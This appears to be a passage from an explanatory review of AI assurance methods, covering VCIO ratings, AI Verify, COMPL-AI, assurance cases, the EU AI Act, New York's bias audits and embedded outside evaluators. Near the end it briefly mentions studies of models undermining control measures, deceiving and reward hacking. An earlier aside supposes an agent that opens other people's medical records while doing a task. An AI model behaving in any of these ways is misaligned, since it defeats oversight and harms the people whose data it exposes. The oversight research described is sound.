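They acknowledge much of this. The method assumes that someone has already worked out which parts rely on which, and they say that having people choose the seeds introduces subjectivity. They doubt that a fully automatic method could judge trustworthiness without human oversight. They also list three limitations: they lacked detailed data on how real AI systems are built, their map doesn't show how a system changes over time, and links alone can't capture ethical and human factors that depend on context.

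The map may be more useful for deciding what to inspect. Papademas and colleagues suggest comparing each component's PageRank with its TrustRank. A component with a high PageRank and a much lower TrustRank is central to the system but poorly connected to anything trusted, so somebody should monitor it. When all four aspects are trusted, M13 fits this description, with a PageRank of 0.34 and a TrustRank of 0.14. A team that found such a component in a real system would have good reason to test it first. The team could then use the test results as seed values in place of the assessor's ones and zeros, although it would first have to decide which tests count as evidence for which requirement.

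## Linking principles to indicators, tests and evidence

Assessors must decide which principle a test result is evidence for before they can count it for or against a system. Some methods centre the assessment on this decision, starting from a full list of principles and attaching evidence to each, such as a metric, a policy document or the record of a meeting. These methods can keep the results for each principle separate, whereas weighted scores and TrustRank reduce them to figures on one scale.

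*Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the British research programme RAi UK, says that people still have to link principles to measurable factors case by case. Four methods make this link in quite different ways: a German rating scheme, Singapore's AI Verify, the COMPL-AI benchmarks, and the assurance case, which comes from safety engineering.

### From a value to something an assessor can observe

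The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) sets out the VCIO (values, criteria, indicators and observables) model. The German engineering association VDE and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. A value is a general concern such as fairness, and criteria define what fulfils or violates it. Assessors usually can't see directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they use indicators as signs. Observables describe what they might find for each indicator, from best to worst.

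The group illustrates the difficulty with a lake. Everyone may want good water quality, but a low phosphate level suits the people who drink the water better than the people who fish in it. Measuring the phosphate doesn't settle whose needs should come first. The group concludes that nobody can deduce criteria from values, or indicators from criteria, so people have to argue for the choice at each level.

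VDE turned the model into a detailed rating scheme two years later. Hauschke and Hildebrandt (2022), in *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation*, cover five values: transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. Each indicator gets a level from A to G. One criterion for fairness is "Assuring fairness during development", and one of its seven indicators is whether the developer has metrics for tracking fairness. These are the observables:

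| Level | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| A | Several metrics that fully match the chosen definition of fairness throughout the system's life, developed with the people concerned and documented publicly |
| B | The same, but without the public documentation |
| C | The same as B, but developed without the people concerned |
| D | Several metrics |
| E | One metric |
| F | Not used |
| G | No metric |

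A bank that tracks one fairness metric for its loan model would get an E. To get from there back up to a rating, the assessor converts the letters to scores, from 0 for A to 6 for G, and takes the rounded average. The bank's results for the whole criterion might look like this:

| Indicator | Finding | Level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | The bank considered its loan officers and its applicants, but not wider society | B | 1 |
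| Target groups | It identified them all and gave reasons | B | 1 |
| Marginalised groups | It identified them but didn't study the risks to them | C | 2 |
| Definition of fairness | It applied one, but only during development | D | 3 |
| Fairness metrics | It has one | E | 4 |
| Bias in the data | It checked for the most common kinds | E | 4 |
| Trade-offs with other aims | It identified none | G | 6 |

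The scores add up to 21, and 21 ÷ 7 = 3, so the bank gets a D for the criterion.

The scheme has two more criteria for fairness, working conditions in the supply chain and ecological sustainability, and all three count equally. If the bank got an A for both, its average would be (3 + 0 + 0) ÷ 3 = 1, and its fairness rating would be a B. Using renewable electricity and treating suppliers well would have raised the rating by two levels, but a rejected applicant who saw a B for fairness would probably think it was about loan decisions. The 2020 report avoided this problem by treating environmental sustainability as a separate value.

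The AI Ethics Impact Group had also recommended against averaging. A good test makes up for a bad one in school grades, but a bad phosphate level lowers a water-quality rating however good the salt level is. The group thought ethical indicators were more like water quality, because each is necessary. Checking a system for bias achieves nothing if nobody then deals with the bias. The group therefore wanted minimum requirements for each rating. Under the strictest version, a rating can't be better than the worst indicator, so the bank would get a G for the criterion. The group admitted that minimum requirements give a company little reason to improve its other indicators, and suggested adding a plus sign for those that exceed the minimum.

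Hauschke and Hildebrandt partly keep this idea. Some indicators can be "negative anchors", which means that a G on one of them gives the whole criterion a G. But none of the seven fairness indicators is marked as an anchor, so a developer with no fairness metric could get a B for the criterion if it did very well on the other six.

A bigger limitation is that the levels for fairness metrics don't depend on the results. A developer could get an A for that indicator even if all its metrics showed that its model treats women much worse than men. Canada's mitigation points have the same limitation.

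### Who sets each level

A project group chose the criteria and indicators and wrote the descriptions for each level. Its members came from companies including BASF, Siemens and SAP, from universities and from the testing company TÜV Süd. None came from a consumer organisation, and the rules for such documents didn't require every interested party to take part. So companies that might one day receive the ratings helped to write the scale. This is common in technical standards, but it is relevant when reading a label.

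An assessor then decides which description fits the product. If the product contains a component bought from a supplier, the supplier can provide its rating, and the company assembling the product may use that rating without rechecking it.

The scheme sets no minimum rating and leaves regulators, companies and users to decide whether a D is good enough. The AI Ethics Impact Group proposed that they base the minimum on how much harm a system could do and how far people depend on its decisions. For example, software that estimates a convict's risk of reoffending would have the same rating whether it helped decide parole or choose a training course, but a parole board could demand a better rating. In the highest of the group's five risk classes, no one should use an automated decision system, whatever its rating.

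The group wanted to show the ratings on a label like the ones for energy efficiency, with a separate letter for each value. A buyer could then see, for example, that a product was strong on reliability but weak on privacy. VDE has continued to work on similar quality labels and standards. Its *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) announces a voluntary standard and an online testing portal for systems below the EU's high-risk threshold.

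### AI Verify

Singapore's version relies less on ratings and more on a file of evidence. The country's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched AI Verify in May 2022 and later set up the non-profit AI Verify Foundation to run it. The foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*, updated in May 2025, has 11 principles. Most have close counterparts among the seven European requirements, though the framework separates some that the European list combines, such as safety, security and robustness.

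Each principle has outcomes, each outcome has processes, and each process has a description of the evidence a company should have. One outcome under fairness is a measurement of how a model's predictions compare with the truth for different groups. In the process for this outcome, the system's owner chooses the fairness metrics and calculates the differences in error rates, and the evidence is the test results. Another process is to consult affected communities about the right definition of fairness, and the evidence is a record of the consultation. For each process, the company marks "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation.

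The consultation applies only to "traditional" AI, meaning models that sort cases or predict a quantity. The framework has no equivalent step for generative AI, such as chatbots, although developers should still collect feedback from people the system affects. This omission seems strange, since people disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is fair at least as much as they disagree about whether a loan decision is fair.

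Most of the evidence consists of documents, and technical tests cover only some of the principles. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the original software tested fairness, explainability and robustness, but couldn't test generative AI. The 2025 update added checks for the risks of generative AI. Companies can now also use a separate tool, Project Moonshot, to run benchmarks and support red-teaming, in which people try to provoke a system into harmful behaviour.

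The online edition of the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks, of which 17 concern safety, 15 transparency and only one explainability. The explainability check is probably that companies should document their reasons and the risks when they choose a model whose output is hard to explain. The framework notes that a particular output may be impossible to explain, and suggests relying more on accountability and clear communication in such cases.

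Software then turns a company's answers into a summary report, which can show customers the processes the company says it has followed. The 2023 toolkit let companies tailor their reports to the system and their own compliance needs, so two companies' reports may not cover the same topics.

AI Verify "does not define ethical standards (i.e. no pass or fail)", according to the 2023 primer. MDDI's *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, the government's launch statement, describes the purpose as validating developers' claims about their own systems, and warns that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe. For generative AI, the company identifies who should decide whether the test scores are acceptable, such as the system's owner, the product manager and the risk team. These people know the product well, but some of them also want to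 launch it.

### What the assurance pilot found

The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA have tried out technical testing on products already in use. In February 2025, they launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired organisations that had deployed generative AI with firms that specialise in testing it. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* is the foundation's main report on the pilot. The testing ran from March to May, and more than 100 people from over 30 organisations took part, according to the foundation.

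EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers concluded human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. This fits the experience with older toolkits, where engineers had trouble relating general metrics to their own products. The conclusion also serves the interests of firms that sell expert testing. The pilot was meant to collect good practice from willing participants, and it had no comparison group of similar, untested products.

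IMDA used the findings to write a "starter kit" for developers. MLex's *Singapore publishes testing report, starter kit for generative AI apps* (2025) lists invented facts, undesirable content and the disclosure of private data among the risks the kit covers.

A second kit, launched on 14 October 2026, is for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that the government introduced it after agents had acted in unintended ways. The kit covers the tools an agent used, the data it accessed and the decisions it made. Telecompaper's *Singapore launches AI testing framework and cyber resilience taskforce* describes a four-step approach that begins with identifying risks and designing tests.

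Checking the steps an agent takes is better than checking only its final answer. An agent might answer a customer's question about a bill correctly after opening the medical records of ten other people, and it would still get full marks on a test of the answer alone. On the same day, IMDA announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026).

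### COMPL-AI: from a law to benchmarks

COMPL-AI relies almost entirely on tests. Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released it in October 2024 as a technical interpretation of the EU AI Act for language models. They took six principles from the Act, which correspond to all of the European expert group's seven requirements except accountability. They divided the principles into technical requirements and chose benchmarks for as many of those as they could.

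One transparency requirement, for example, is that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. The corresponding benchmark checks whether a model denies being an AI when asked. The test fits the requirement closely, though a company could still build a website that hides this fact from customers who never ask.

Other tests match their principles less closely. For interpretability, the researchers used tests of calibration, but a model's confidence can match its accuracy even if no one can explain its answers. For copyright, they tested whether models reproduced passages from particular books, which reveals little about whether they reproduce news articles, photographs or computer code.

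They had no adequate benchmark for explainability or for corrigibility, meaning that people can correct or stop a system. Human oversight poses a more basic problem because it depends on the staff who supervise a model and the authority they have. A benchmark that only sends questions to the model can't observe either.

Tests of 12 models revealed shortcomings in their robustness, safety, diversity and fairness, and in the benchmarks used. The results are useful for showing what the tests don't cover. But a reader who sees a column of good scores may not notice what is missing, and a high average doesn't show that a company has met its legal duties.

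### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is good enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for railways, aircraft and nuclear plants. The author states a top claim, divides it into sub-claims and attaches evidence to each. The author also records the assumptions each piece of evidence depends on, so that a reviewer can challenge them.

Take the lender from the earlier example, whose model approves 80% of the people who would repay in both group A and group B. The bank might write this case:

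| Part | Content | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim | The model is fair enough to use for small personal loans | The three sub-claims below | Together, they cover everything that matters for fairness here |
| Sub-claim 1 | Among people who would repay, approval rates in the two groups differ by at most five percentage points | An equal opportunity difference of 0, from a trial in which the bank lent to all 200 applicants to see who repaid | The people in the trial resemble future applicants |
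| Sub-claim 2 | The people affected accept equal opportunity as the right measure of fairness | A consultation with applicants and debt advisers | Those consulted represent the people affected |
| Sub-claim 3 | Applicants can get a wrong decision reversed | Staff reviewed 40 appeals and reversed six decisions | Rejected applicants know that they can appeal |

The fairness metric appears once, as evidence for sub-claim 1. It can't show that equal opportunity is the right thing to measure, so the consultation is meant to establish that.

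A reviewer could begin by questioning the metric. A difference of exactly 0 looks like excellent evidence, but the trial included only 60 people in group A who repaid and 30 in group B. The 95% margin of error for the difference is roughly:

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 60 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 30) = 0.175

The true gap could easily be 10 or 15 percentage points in either direction, so the evidence doesn't establish sub-claim 1. The bank would need about 490 repayers from each group to reduce the margin of error to five points. It could run a bigger trial, or weaken the top claim for now and use the model only alongside a loan officer who reviews every rejection.

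A larger trial wouldn't resolve doubt about the consultation. If it turned out that everyone the bank had consulted already had a loan, sub-claim 2 would lose its support. The metric would still be 0, but the reviewer would no longer have good reason to think that it measured the right thing. Rejected applicants from group B might care more that the bank approves 38% of their group and 56% of the other.

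One weak sub-claim can greatly reduce confidence in the top claim. If the top claim needs all three sub-claims, and a reviewer is 90% confident in each and treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. If confidence in the consultation falls to 50%, that chance drops to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 41%. Sub-claims often aren't independent, since the same team may have produced all the evidence. Without assuming independence, the second figure could be anywhere from 30% to 50%.

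The confidence figures are judgements, so the 41% can't be taken very seriously. The upper limit is more important. The top claim can't be more certain than its weakest necessary part, however strong the rest of the evidence is.

Assurance cases have an obvious weakness because the author starts from the conclusion. Someone who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case was badly flawed and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for decades.

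The bank could make a similar mistake by leaving something out. Its case doesn't cover older applicants, so if the model treated them badly, all three sub-claims could still be true and only the assumption beside the top claim would be false. A reviewer independent of the bank could help by looking for missing sub-claims, but would need to understand lending as well as logic.

### What happens to a principle without a good test

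Redress, which no test of a model can reveal, is a hard case for all four methods. This is how each would handle it for the bank:

| Method | A principle without a good test | Redress at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| VCIO | The assessor rates procedures and documents | A better rating if people have an office to contact |
| AI Verify | The company provides documents, and records risks it can't measure | A policy that includes a way to seek recourse |
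| COMPL-AI | The principle gets no score, or a score from a loosely related test | Nothing |
| Assurance case | The author uses other evidence, or leaves the sub-claim visibly unsupported | The record of 40 appeals |

COMPL-AI has the narrowest coverage but gives the clearest results within it. VCIO and AI Verify include redress but rely on weaker evidence. RAi UK warns that compliance assessments can turn into "box-ticking", and this risk is greatest where a document replaces a test result. McCormack and Bendechache nevertheless consider a questionnaire stage necessary for a full assessment, because many principles have no metrics and automated methods can't work without them.

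AI Verify has the most explicit rule for risks that a company can't measure. The company should identify these risks, explain why it can't measure them, and give its reasons for tolerating them. It should also keep tracking them, for example by reviewing them regularly and telling the people they might affect. The rule is sensible and would improve the other methods too, but the company still decides how much risk is tolerable, usually on behalf of other people.

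An assurance case can work best here because it accepts any kind of evidence and shows what each piece is for. The appeals record is better evidence of redress than a policy document because it shows that staff changed some decisions. But this advantage depends on the honesty and skill of whoever writes the case. The method does not require the bank to include redress, whereas the fixed lists in VCIO and AI Verify make an omission easier to spot. It would be sensible to take the list of principles from one of them and require the assurance case to address each entry.

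There is little evidence on whether linking principles to indicators, tests and evidence leads to better decisions. The AI Ethics Impact Group calls its worked examples a suggestion and "work-in-progress", and neither its report nor the later rating scheme includes a trial of whether the ratings change what buyers or developers do. The published conclusions of Singapore's pilot cover how to test products, but not whether testing led companies to fix, delay or abandon them. The Nimrod review shows that an assurance case can fail badly, but it concerns a single accident, so we can't infer from it how often such cases prevent accidents.

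A fairly cheap experiment could start to fill this gap. Researchers could give procurement officers the same set of AI products, some with serious faults known to the researchers. Some officers would get only the developers' ordinary documents, while others would also get a VCIO label, an AI Verify report, COMPL-AI scores or an assurance case. The researchers could then count how many officers in each group rejected the faulty products and how many rejected good ones.

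## Who carries out the assessment, and what the law accepts

Critics who call self-assessment subjective may mean that it relies on judgement or that the company assessing itself wants a good result. These problems have different remedies.

Suppose ten employees score their product's transparency on ALTAI's scale from 0 to 4, and a fair score would be 2. Their scores vary because they judge differently, but they all want the product to sell, so each adds a point. Averaging the ten scores removes most of the variation and gives about 3. Asking another ten employees would only make the 3 look more certain. A single outsider wouldn't add the extra point but could still honestly arrive at a 1 or a 3.

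A method can have either problem without the other:

| | The assessor wants a good result | The assessor has little or no stake |
|---|---|---|
| The method needs a lot of judgement | A company fills in ALTAI | A panel of unpaid experts inspects a system |
| The method needs little judgement | A bank calculates its own approval gap | An outside auditor calculates the same gap |

Independence is a matter of degree, since an auditor whom the company pays may want to be hired again.

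### What developers and outsiders report

Reuel and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how self-interest affects what people report. They collected 186 reports that developers released with their models, and 248 later sources such as research papers and leaderboards, of which 211 came entirely from third parties. They scored from 0 to 3 how much detail these sources gave on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

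Developers' reports averaged 0.77, and third parties' averaged 2.64. The quarterly averages for the 186 release reports give an overall average of about 0.56, so the 0.77 probably also includes developers' later reports.

The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers found third-party papers by searching for each topic, so any paper sampled for bias already dealt with bias. But they scored every release report on all seven topics, including those it didn't cover. A release report could therefore easily get a 0 on a topic, which could hardly happen to a third-party paper.

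Changes over time are better evidence of self-interest, because developers stopped reporting things they had once reported. Release reports averaged 2.25 for environmental costs in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 three years later. These averages cover only four and eleven models respectively, but the researchers also found that reports became less detailed across successive models from the same developer. Developers had already reported energy use, so a lack of methods can't explain the decline.

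The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said evaluations often went ahead only if they would "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the decline in reporting.

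Although outsiders have less stake in a good result than developers do, they often lack the information to fill every gap. They can test a published model for bias, but they usually need the developer's help to find out how much energy its training used or how much the data labellers earned. Only 8% of developers' release reports covered working conditions, and third parties hardly covered them at all.

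### Who assesses a system under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must complete a conformity assessment before selling the system or putting it into use. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI* defines this assessment as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. High-risk uses include sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.

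For some systems, the provider has to involve a notified body, which is an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The European Commission's *Article 43* gives the rules:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition, that fully follow the official technical standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
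| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

The Act calls a provider's assessment of its own system internal control. The provider checks its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration that the system complies. As well as reading the documents, a notified body can examine the training data and run its own tests. If that isn't enough, it can get access to the model itself.

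A bank that built its own loan model would therefore assess it without any outside check. It would have to judge, for example, whether its human oversight was adequate, and it would have an interest in finding that it was. Both problems described at the start of this section would apply.

Whether an independent body has to examine the Copenhagen cardiac arrest software could depend on whether the software is a medical device. The expert panel listed this question among its concerns but couldn't answer it. Software that evaluates emergency calls is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so its provider could normally assess it alone. If the software is also a medical device, the device rules determine the procedure, and they would probably require a notified body.

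Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products, without an outside assessor, if they follow all the relevant standards. When a product contains high-risk AI, manufacturers keep this option only if they also follow standards or official specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system.

Internal control is defensible because the provider knows the system best, and there may be too few qualified notified bodies to examine every hiring tool in Europe. Authorities can demand the documents later, so a provider that signs a false declaration risks being fined. But an authority may not look until somebody has been harmed. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other listed uses, but it must first consider how well internal control has worked and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

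Notified bodies can also fail. The provider chooses the body and pays it, which gives the body a commercial reason to be easy to work with. For years, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland inspected the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants, without discovering that the company was filling many of them with unapproved industrial silicone. PIP had hidden this from the inspectors. Even an honest outside assessor can rely too heavily on the documents a company provides.

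### The missing standards

Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are supposed to help providers comply with the law. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An authority can rebut this "presumption of conformity" by showing that the system breaks the law.

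The standards also affect who carries out the assessment. Providers of biometric systems must use a notified body until there are standards or official specifications for those systems. After that, providers that follow them in full can choose to assess themselves. Providers of hiring software assess themselves whether or not standards exist, but without standards they have nothing official to measure their systems against.

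The standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, says the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

In response, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The regulation was signed on 8 July 2026, according to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Parliament voted on the final text on 16 June, so the adoption date of 29 May in its timeline must be a mistake.

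The delay could continue to have an effect after the new dates pass. A provider that puts a system on the market before the relevant date can generally go on selling the same model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A company with a doubtful hiring tool therefore has a reason to launch it by November 2027 and avoid significant design changes afterwards.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the EU has only given itself more time. In Raposo's view, the main problem is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and a later date doesn't change that. People who think the Act demands too little could make the same complaint about the delay. The delay was still probably better than starting on time, since providers would have had to show compliance without an agreed way of doing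 so. That defence will be much weaker if the remaining standards aren't ready by December 2027.

The finished standards may set few numerical pass marks. The quality management standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which lists things a provider must have, such as testing procedures and a system for managing data. A company could follow every procedure and still build an inaccurate model. The standards on accuracy and bias could set numerical limits, but Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose. One threshold is unlikely to suit both exam marking and border control, so the standards will probably describe how providers should choose and justify a threshold without specifying the number.

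One useful safeguard in Article 9 is that providers must define their metrics and thresholds before testing. But a bank could still choose a lenient threshold, write down its reasons and pass its own test. Someone outside the bank would have to read its documentation to object.

### One calculation in New York City

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer can't use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

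The city also prescribes the calculation. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group. The result is called the impact ratio, and it works like the selection-rate ratio in fairness toolkits. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample:

impact ratio = share of the group above the median ÷ share of the highest-scoring group above the median

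Suppose a tool scores 60 men and 40 women, and 36 of the men and 14 of the women score above the median. That is 60% of the men and 35% of the women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.60, or 0.58.

This leaves the auditor little to judge, but the published ratio may not describe what happens to applicants. If the employer interviews only the ten people with the highest scores, and nine of them are men, 15% of the men and 2.5% of the women get an interview. The ratio for interviews is 0.17, far worse than the published 0.58.

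The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. Age and disability aren't included. The software in the earlier example, which shortlists half the men and half the women but rejects most older women, would have a perfect impact ratio of 1 for sex.

The law has no pass mark either. An employer with a ratio of 0.3 could publish it and go on using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws. For hiring software, the two laws compare as follows:

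| | New York City | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessment covers | Impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity | Risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and more |
| Who assesses | An independent auditor | The provider |
| Pass mark | None | Mostly for the provider to set and justify |
| What the public sees | The ratios | An entry in an EU database |

New York's approach looks better protected against self-interest, but employers have a lot of influence over whether an audit happens. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and the employer usually decides whether its own tool qualifies. An employer that says a recruiter always makes the final decision may conclude that it needs no audit.

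For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18, less than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. An outsider can't tell whether any one of the other employers broke the law, used no automated hiring tool, or decided that the law didn't cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the minimum acceptable under the four-fifths rule. This may be because the tools selected people from different groups at similar rates, but it may also be because employers that saw a bad ratio stopped using the tool or decided that the law didn't apply. The published ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general.

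The city has done little to find out. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Job applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know exists. The department had also looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

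This gap is surprising for a law built around a simple calculation. The department's harder task was deciding which tools the law covered and whether employers had complied. Two public bodies with no obvious stake in the companies reached very different results on these questions, though some of the difference may come from how thoroughly each one looked.

### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Developers of the most advanced models have begun to give outside evaluators access voluntarily, which could address the lack of information that Reuel and colleagues describe. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, were getting much the same access as the company's own employees. The company says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate.

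Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings from its reports, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) points out that the company can't veto METR's conclusions.

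OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They can publish their findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each has a defined task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods people use to control them. The team will look at training, tests and OpenAI's internal use of the models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking.

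Transluce's task is unusual because it is assessing OpenAI's tests. If those tests miss most deception, a good score is weak evidence that a model is honest. OpenAI's staff may struggle to notice such a weakness because they designed the tests themselves.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors and the work they will do, but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. The restrictions matter because an evaluator with a fixed task may never see evidence that would suggest a different question.

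Others doubt that the evaluators are independent enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

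The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic could end METR's access, which a bank can't do to its supervisor, and METR couldn't stop Anthropic from releasing a model. The social ties are also a concern, though a strict rule against them might exclude many of the people who know enough to do the work. METR is also one of OpenAI's assessors, so a blind spot at one small organisation could affect what the public learns about two leading developers.

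Even so, an outsider who can read private documents can correct a company's public account. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an example from before METR's team moved in. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR read the private version, calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

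Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but many readers would have taken it to mean a figure well below two. They could learn otherwise only because METR had seen the private report and could publish its view. Much of the evidence remained confidential, so readers couldn't check the 1.97 themselves and had to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's.

Evaluators can help readers interpret their reports by saying what a company has kept out of them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it mentions every redaction important to its conclusions. Apollo Research has secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI. Readers can use this information to tell whether an evaluator looked for a problem and found none, or never had the chance to look.
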